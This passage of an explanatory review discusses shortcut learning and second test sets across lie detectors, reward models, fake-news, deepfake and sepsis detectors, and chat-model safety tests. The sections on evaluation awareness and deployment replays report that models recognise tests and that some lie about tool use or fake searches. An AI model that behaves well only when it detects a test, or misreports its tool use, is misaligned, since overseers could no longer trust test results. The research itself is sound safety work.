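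There are probably more cues to find. On another model, Gemma 4, the same earlier probe passed all three tests and still had an AUC of 0.17 in the role-play test. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual role. A probe that judges answers against the character's beliefs is wrong by that definition, but could be right if lying meant contradicting those beliefs.

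#### Doubtful labels and better training data

A detector can also get a low score because the test labels are wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has only learned to repeat a false sentence isn't lying, so a good detector shouldn't flag it.

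Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie whose written reasoning revealed the belief they were hiding. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The detectors' AUCs fell less, to between 0.62 and 0.75, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from thresholds that didn't transfer.

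More varied training data may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 28 families of examples, balanced for length, and got strong results in the kind of setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes weak.

### Reward models that hardly need the picture

A *reward model* predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. If it relies on a shortcut, those models may learn to exploit the shortcut instead of giving better answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models for questions about images. They trained one reward model on each of three data sets of human or machine preferences, then tested every model on all three. This is a harder test than leaving out one data set at a time, because each model learns from a single collection process.

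The models chose the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on their own test sets and 68.1% on the other data sets, where guessing would score 50%. The model trained on the POVID data set scored 100.0% on its own test set and as little as 47.8% elsewhere.

The models barely needed the images. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy on the models' own test sets fell by only 1.2 points. Even models trained with images lost just 2.8 points when tested without them. So the text alone must reveal which answer is preferred. In POVID, for example, the rejected answers are good answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often add descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant details without using the image.

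Answer length is another possible cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of the pairs in one data set but only 31.5% in POVID, so a model that learned from the first to prefer long answers would usually be wrong on the second. But length explains only a little of the problem, because text-only models stayed almost as accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets.

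To see whether the text cues mattered on new data, they divided each outside test set into pairs that a text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. The models with access to images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be harder, but a model that made good use of the images shouldn't fail so often on the same pairs as the text-only model.

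Li and colleagues then used the text-only model to improve training by giving more weight to the examples it got wrong, since those are the ones where the picture is needed. Accuracy on the other data sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Fomin's reweighting did not produce a similar improvement. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues could isolate the unwanted cue by deleting the images, whereas Fomin could only balance data sets, labels or categories of attack and hope that this balanced the cue too.

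### Fake news, sarcasm and the length of a text

The clearest collapse in these studies is in Haroon (2026), *When Benchmarks Mislead*, which covers detectors of fake news and sarcasm. Haroon trained a multilingual language model on one data set and tested it on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on the other data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 92.9% | 50.1% |
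| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT (English news) | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| ISOT | WELFake | 100.0% | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | TweetEval (tweets) | 78.7% | 64.0% |

In the first row, the model called 99.7% of the articles fake, although only half of them were. Haroon attributes this to article length. Fake articles in Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real ones are mostly short agency reports. In Notri-Fact, both real and fake articles average 160 to 170 words, so a model that had learned "long means fake" would call nearly all of them fake. The model trained on Notri-Fact couldn't have learned this rule, and it did much better when tested on Ax-to-Grind.

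This explanation fits well, but Haroon didn't test it directly. Cutting every article in Ax-to-Grind to 50 words hardly changed the model's F1 on its own test set (0.922 instead of 0.929), so the model didn't need the full difference in length to do well there. Some of the difference also remained after the cut, since many real articles were already shorter than 50 words. The decisive experiment would be to test the model trained on the shortened articles on Notri-Fact articles that were also shortened.

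Length is a weaker explanation for the English results. Haroon's model received only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, and typical articles in both English data sets are longer than that, so the model usually had no information about their full length. A model that had learned to recognise the Reuters articles in ISOT, the corpus Verma audited, would have few useful cues in WELFake, which draws on several sources. That doesn't explain why the model trained on WELFake also failed on ISOT.

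Tweets are harder to classify than forum posts, which accounts for most of the drop of almost 15 points in the sarcasm result. A model trained on tweets scored only 68.5% on new tweets, less than five points above the model trained on forum posts. When a model does worse on a left-out data set, it helps to check how well a model trained on that data set does there. Haroon describes the opposite experiment, training on tweets and testing on forum posts, both as a collapse and as a run that failed for technical reasons, so it isn't usable evidence.

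### Data sets that share their makers' habits

Leaving out a data set exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't also work on the remaining data sets. This condition often fails because researchers in the same field read each other's papers, copy each other's instructions and reuse each other's examples. In Fomin's pool, about 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, were exact copies of prompts in another data set, so the training data still contained parts of some left-out sets.

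Fomin also left out whole categories of data sets. The classifier caught 71.1% of direct requests for harmful content when Fomin left the two data sets of such requests out of training one at a time, but 44.6% when both were missing. Training on one data set had therefore helped the classifier catch requests in the other. The classifier may have learned something real about harmful requests or a style that the two data sets share, and the scores can't show which.

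The lie detectors are more worrying because several of their training data sets have a system prompt that reveals whether the answer is honest, often by telling the model to lie. A probe that learns to recognise such instructions from one of these data sets could pass a test on another. If all K data sets share this flaw, leaving them out one by one will never reveal it.

Fomin recommends choosing data sets that differ in format and type of attack, and checking how easily a classifier can tell them apart. This is sensible, but data sets that are easy to tell apart can still share the shortcut that a detector learns. Even testing on a varied pool only roughly predicts accuracy on the next data set. Across Fomin's 17 left-out sets, the Llama classifier's accuracy ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. Real attackers also change their methods once they know a detector exists, while the attacks in a published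 data set stay the same.

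## Drawing the test set from actual use

The most direct second test set is a random sample of the inputs a system receives in actual use. The error rate on this sample matters most because it estimates the error rate users experience. Unlike a designed test such as HANS, the sample also shows how often each cue is misleading in practice.

A random sample of actual use is hard to get. Medical records and conversations are private, and a sample limited to people who consent is no longer random. Real cases also lack reliable labels, and experts need time to supply them.

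A system already in use can also affect the labels it is tested on. Suppose 100 of an army's photographs contain tanks, its detector flags 60 of those, and analysts check only the flagged photographs. Nobody finds the tanks in the other 40, so the records will show that the detector caught every tank.

### Fakes that people met online

Deepfakes are pictures, videos and recordings that AI has made or altered to pass as real. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Most earlier collections consisted of fakes that researchers had generated themselves. The new items came from posts that X users had marked as possibly manipulated and from TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit site where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit links or files. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5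 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

Seven people labelled the items by searching for the original source, reading fact-checkers' articles and looking for signs such as lips that didn't match the voice. They discarded items they couldn't classify. When the team lead rechecked about a tenth of the items, the two labels differed for 7% to 9% of them, mostly because one person had chosen "unknown". One person chose "real" and the other "fake" in at most 2.1% of cases.

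Chandra and colleagues then tested nine open-source detectors. They also retrained each one on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the other 40%. The AUCs were:

| Medium | Detector | Earlier benchmarks | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Deepfake-Eval-2024, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
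| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Most of the detectors did little better than guessing until they were retrained. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned correlations found only in the academic data sets. That is plausible, but the fakes had also changed. GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, and retraining cut this difference to 5.4%. Videos that mixed real and fake faces were also harder, since most detectors label a whole video as either real or fake.

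The items are also harder than typical online media, because people tended to submit what they couldn't judge for themselves. They are a sample of what a checking service receives, and a detector that scanned every post on a social network would process many easier cases.

Retraining helped the audio detectors most. But the 40% used for testing came from the same collection as the retraining data, so some of the improvement could come from new shortcuts.

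The best commercial detectors had AUCs of 0.79 for video, 0.93 for audio and 0.90 for images. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped to produce some of the labels used for scoring. When labellers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if they could hear signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

None of the commercial detectors reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues consider that level achievable because their labellers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. This is a demanding standard, since the labellers could look up where a clip came from and the detectors had only the file.

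### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model.

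In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied no training data, tested the model on nearly 40,000 of its hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one in five patients, and only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis.

Much of the difference came from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he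 did not think its analysis was wrong.

The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise a patient's score, much as a chest tube on an X-ray can reveal a collapsed lung. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They recalculated the AUC using only the scores from before certain events. For comparison, they built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, without information about orders.

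| Scores included | Epic's model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Also before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so they would learn little from an alert after that order. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures affected the AUC the most. Using only the scores from before a culture was ordered gave an AUC of 0.53. Clinicians often order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis.

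However, the orders don't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information is available earlier in a stay, and the comparison model, which had no orders to rely on, also lost 0.09. Kamran and colleagues also gave each stay its highest score up to the cut-off, so an earlier cut-off left patients with sepsis less time to get a high score. These effects may account for more than half of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost. The extra loss suggests that it used clinicians' orders as a cue. Whether or not it did, it gave no useful warning before the doctors acted.

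#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis.

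Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues included only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. False alarms remained common, with only 13% to 26% of flagged patients having sepsis at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

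These labels may not be independent of the model. Hospitals using the consensus definition count an infection as suspected only if clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. Doctors at all four health systems were receiving the new version's alerts, so an alert could prompt the culture and antibiotics that later made it count as correct. An untreated patient could not count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed noticeably since the new version arrived, and the old version had already been sending alerts. This makes a large effect less likely, but the rate could stay steady even if different patients were getting the label.

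A *silent* test avoids the first problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports one on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.89 under the consensus definition of sepsis, 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The model and its scores were the same each time, so the choice of definition alone changed the AUC by as much as 0.09.

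Under the consensus definition, excluding scores generated after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but excluding those generated after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues still conclude that performance before clinical recognition was not significantly worse. Average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the lactate restriction, so the restriction may also have changed which patients were compared. The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one, but the lactate result leaves some doubt.

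When a model is trained at each hospital, these tests can also miss shortcuts based on local habits, such as which patients get a certain medical test. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits to the same system in 2024, so such a shortcut would probably still work. That may be acceptable for a model used only there.

### Tests that a chat model can recognise

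Developers often test whether a chat model misbehaves by giving it scenarios that researchers wrote or another model generated, such as a chance to cheat without being caught. These scenarios can contain signs that they are tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects those signs would pass, but might behave differently with real users. Such a model relies on a shortcut in which the cue is any sign that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

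Training on scenarios like those in the tests can strengthen the cue. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes this happening with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that one set of artificial test scenarios closely resembled some it had used in training. During that training, the share of these test scenarios in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

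A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes of internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with AUCs above 0.7.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models questions such as whether the conversation served a real need or had been constructed to measure performance. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can answer the question when asked may not consider it unprompted.

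They also found that this kind of measurement can be confounded by which model wrote the replies. The real conversations came from several chat models, and every judge model rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores for real conversations. A researcher who took all the real conversations from one model and all the tests from another could therefore be measuring how well judges tell the two models apart.

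### Replaying real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI have built tests from real conversations to avoid these signs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
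4. Look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and use another model to count the known kinds.
5. After release, count the same kinds in real conversations with the new model and compare.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To protect privacy, they included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed names and other identifying details. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to the kinds of conversations they kept.

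#### Could the model tell?

Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on conventional tests, real conversations and replays. A separate copy of the model classified each as a test or real use, and two monitoring programs searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs of awareness.

| Measure | Conventional alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classified it as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
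| GPT-5.2 reasoned that its alignment was being tested | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

For replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The copy usually recognised conventional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

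The comparison favoured the replays, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations begun by an older one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation, and the original model still influenced whether judges thought the conversation was real. They did not show that models detect replays unprompted, but a new model could in principle learn to recognise its predecessor's style.

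Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simpler check, comparing how often the model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. A large difference suggests that the tests look artificial. The report acknowledges that a model may be aware of being tested without saying so.

#### Did the forecasts come true?

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. They used replays to forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 without looking at the results, and reconstructed forecasts for earlier releases. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time.

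OpenAI's usual tests include prompts chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. For the kinds of misbehaviour they cover, these tests predicted the direction of such changes 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replays. Both methods start from real prompts, so the replays' advantage probably comes from sampling at random instead of selecting difficult cases.

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. The replays were more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

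The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The large errors remained, which showed that the errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

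Replays are harder to make realistic for agents, because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and online services. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judging model asked to pick the real ending from a pair chose the wrong one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services. After that, the judging model chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

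Researchers outside the company can't access its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

#### What the forecasts can't check

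The forecast could look accurate even if the labels were wrong, because the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies before and after release. If it missed a certain kind of deception, both the predicted and the actual rates would be too low. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had checked earlier, but some labels depend on the tested model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning.

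Rare failures are also likely to be missing from the sample. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Developers still need artificial scenarios for such cases, even though models can often recognise these scenarios as tests.

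## Telling a shortcut from other causes of a lower score

A lower score on a second test set shows that the two sets differ in some way that matters to the model. It doesn't show that the model used a shortcut. Suppose a tank detector goes only by the shape of the tank. It could still do worse on another army's photographs for any of these reasons:

| Cause | How it could happen with tanks | Check |
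|---|---|---|
| Chance | The new set is small and happens to include many awkward pictures | Calculate the gap's margin of error |
| Changed class balance | Only 1% of the new pictures contain a tank, so most alarms are false | Compare sensitivity, specificity and AUC |
| Different label definitions | The other army counts armoured cars as tanks | Have the same people label samples of both sets by the same rules |
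| Label errors | A tired clerk mislabelled some pictures | Recheck the labels in both sets |
| Harder examples | The tanks are further away | Give people both tests |
| Inputs of a kind never seen in training | The new pictures come from a night-vision camera | Score familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately |

Several of these causes can lower a score at the same time, along with a shortcut. Finding one cause therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut unless that cause is large enough to explain the whole gap.

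### How large a gap could chance produce?

Suppose a model gets 90% of 10,000 original test examples right and 80% of 500 new ones. The gap is 10 points, and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 10,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or 3.6 points, so the true gap is probably between 6.4 and 13.6 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

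Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 new examples. A million original examples would reduce the margin only to 3.5 points, whereas about 2,100 new examples would halve it. With just 50 new examples, the margin would be 11 points and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than ten X-rays of different patients, so the real margin is often wider. The formula also applies to only one trained model. A claim about a training method should be based on several trained copies, since copies that score equally on the original test can score differently on other data.

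### When the disease is rarer

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each use the same pneumonia detector, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 1,000 patients. Their shares of patients with pneumonia are close to those at Mount Sinai and in Indiana in Zech and colleagues' study.

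| | 34% have pneumonia | 1% have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 340 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 306 | 9 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 660 | 990 |
| Of these, flagged | 66 | 99 |
| Share of flagged patients who have pneumonia | 82% | 8% |

The second hospital has many more healthy patients who can trigger a false alarm, but the model is no worse at recognising pneumonia there. Accuracy stays at 90% only because sensitivity and specificity are equal here. If they were 70% and 95%, accuracy would rise from 86.5% to 94.8% at the second hospital, which could hide a real loss in performance.

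The AUC is the same at both hospitals. It is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so it depends only on how scores are distributed within each group, not on how many patients are in each group.

This holds only if sick patients look alike at the two hospitals, and healthy ones do too. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls this *label shift*, where the disease rate changes but the disease presents the same way. A hospital with fewer cases may also have milder ones, and then the AUC can fall too. So if the share of alarms that are correct falls sharply while the AUC holds steady, a change in class balance is a good explanation. If the AUC also falls, something else has probably changed.

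### Labels that differ or are wrong

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argued that chest X-ray models do badly on new collections because of differences in the labels rather than the images. When other teams relabelled some of the NIH images, their labels often differed from the originals. For pneumonia, agreement measured by F1 was as low as 10%. A model that had learned to label pneumonia exactly as one team did would score very badly against the other team's labels.

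Cohen and colleagues also reported that models transferred well between collections for some findings, such as an enlarged heart, but not for others. They thought this pattern would be surprising if only the images had changed. But shortcuts could also produce it, because they can differ between findings. For example, a model can use a chest tube to predict a collapsed lung but not an enlarged heart. Cohen and colleagues also saw that some models trained on different collections agreed closely with each other and still had low AUCs. This suggests that the test labels caused the low scores, unless the models shared a shortcut.

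Relabelling directly checks whether the labels explain the lower score. Rafferty and Rajan had labels from two public X-ray collections reviewed by two radiologists, who disagreed with a substantial number of them. But relabelling doesn't always close the gap, and it didn't for DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 models.

One photograph can also have several correct labels. A picture of a desk may show a screen and a mug too, and a model that answers "screen" counts as wrong if the only accepted label is "desk". *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that remain on ImageNet, notes that some images have no correct label.

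In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined how much images with more than one valid label contribute to the accuracy drop on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test. They found that about 48% of the new images had multiple valid labels, compared with 16% of the old ones. With the usual single-label scoring, the 315 models they tested lost about 6 to 14 points on the new images. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

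This result may be less conclusive than it seems, because different teams relabelled the two sets. If the team that relabelled the new images accepted extra labels more readily, models would get more credit on those images and the drop would look too small.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues avoided this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) by using the same reviewers for both sets. Three of the researchers judged all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given on 40,683 old and new images. Every model still scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new images. Anzaku and colleagues report that Shankar's team found several valid labels for 30.0% of a sample of old images and 34.4% of new ones, a much smaller difference than that between 16% and 48%.

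Multiple labels probably explain some of the ImageNet drop, but not nearly all of it. It is hard to say how much because Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test, and Anzaku and colleagues point out that it is unclear which one Shankar's sample came from.

Reviewers should also recheck answers that the original labels counted as correct, because rechecking only the model's mistakes can raise its score but never lower it.

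### Harder for whom?

One way to measure an image's difficulty is to see how much models disagree about it. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) trained several copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and averaged their predicted probabilities for each test image. An image gets a high *confusion score* if the average is spread over many classes. The mean score was 0.357 on the original test set and 0.550 on the new test set from Recht and colleagues. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images with high scores.

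But this measure can't distinguish an image that is inherently hard from one that lacks a shortcut. The confusing images included objects with unusual colours or backgrounds, which may be hard for the networks because they lack an accidental cue the networks rely on. Shortcuts can also produce confident mistakes, such as classifying an airplane above the sea as a ship, and these get low confusion scores.

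People are a better comparison because they didn't learn what an airplane is from CIFAR-10. If they do equally well on both test sets, the new examples are still recognisable and their labels fair.

Shankar and colleagues ran this comparison on ImageNet, with five of the researchers as the test subjects. Naming 1,000 classes is hard without preparation, so they practised on 3,000 old images and wrote a guide to the differences between similar classes. Each then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images, shuffled together, with 100 training pictures per class for reference. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. Any valid label counted as correct:

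| | Original ImageNet | New ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

No person's score changed by more than a point. The margin of error for each change is about 2 points, and the models' losses were well above that. Persons A, B and C had seen the images months earlier while reviewing labels, but D and E had not, and their results were similar. Person A started below the two best models and still lost far less than they did, so people's scores did not hold steady only because they were nearly perfect to begin with.

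Shankar and colleagues conclude that even small changes in a data set are a real problem for neural networks. Their result is strong evidence that bad labels and unrecognisable pictures are not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that the new images are harder, because an image can be harder for a network or a hurried online worker but not for a trained person with time to look. Engstrom and colleagues found that workers did select the new images less often.

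People and models also had different weaknesses. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The people mainly had trouble telling breeds and species apart, and there is no reason the new collection should have made that harder. On inanimate objects, they scored between 96.7% and 99.8% on both sets.

A human baseline therefore can't prove that a model used a shortcut. It is most useful when people also score lower, as they did on HANS, because at least part of the model's drop may then be due to harder examples.

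### Dividing the gap into parts

Researchers can also calculate how much of a gap in scores comes from different inputs and how much from a different relation between input and label. A change only in the inputs is called *covariate shift*, and a change only in how inputs relate to labels is called *concept shift*, but real collections usually differ in both ways.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two processes on inputs that are common in both. Let R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> be the model's error rates on the original and second test sets. The method needs labelled examples from both:

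1. Train a separate classifier to tell from the input alone which set an example came from. Suppose it sees equal numbers from each.
2. Weight each original example by the classifier's probability that it came from the second set, and each second-set example by the probability that it came from the original. Examples that could have come from either set now count most.
3. Calculate the model's weighted error rates, S<sub>A</sub> on the original examples and S<sub>B</sub> on the second ones. Both now describe the same mix of inputs, so any difference between them comes from the labels.
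4. Split the gap into three parts:

R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub> = (S<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>) + (S<sub>B</sub> − S<sub>A</sub>) + (R<sub>B</sub> − S<sub>B</sub>)

The first part is large if the shared inputs are harder than typical inputs in the original data. The middle part measures the change in the relation between input and label. The last part is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the original data.

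To test the method, Cai and colleagues created accuracy gaps with known causes. They trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job, but left out education. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so the same recorded details relate differently to employment there. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the gap of about 8.4 points to this changed relation, with a standard error of about one point. After the researchers added education to the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

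Another test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under and evaluated on the general population. This time, the method correctly attributed 17.2 of the roughly 17.4 points lost to inputs that were rare or absent in training.

#### Which part is the shortcut?

Attributing a gap to different inputs or to a different relation doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut, because the attribution depends on which features the comparison counts as the input. In the tank example with perfect shapes, the sky rule has a gap of 48 points. If the input is both shape and sky, a tank under a blue sky is a tank in both sets, so the relation hasn't changed. The method would attribute 44.5 points to inputs that were rare in training and 3.5 to shared inputs being harder. If the input is only the sky, the inputs are identical in both sets, and the method would attribute all 48 points to the changed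 relation.

The choice of features matters just as much with real images. Cai and colleagues studied two networks that classify satellite images, and compared images from two periods using each network's own internal features. Both networks had a gap of about 7 points between the periods. For the network with standard training, almost none of the gap came from a changed relation between features and labels. The other network had been trained to make images from the two periods hard to tell apart, and 5.3 points of its gap came from a changed relation. Its features looked more alike across the two periods but no longer predicted the same labels.

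#### A missing fact about Puerto Rico

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this method in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* to build WhyShift, a benchmark of performance gaps on tabular data such as census records. One model, trained on data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. The researchers attributed 89% of the 10.3-point gap to a change in the relation between input and label.

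Liu and colleagues then looked for the people who accounted for the gap. They trained one model for each place and fitted a small decision tree to show where the two models disagreed most, which was mainly on college-educated people in fields such as business and education. The researchers suspected that language mattered, because such jobs require a lot of communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency to the data, the gap fell to 2.1 points.

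This gap came largely from missing information, so the original model may not have used any accidental cue. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the cause of one gap may not explain another. Still, changes in the relation between input and label accounted for most of the loss in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of places or periods with a drop of more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be rarer with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to choose the label.

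#### Scanner or annotator?

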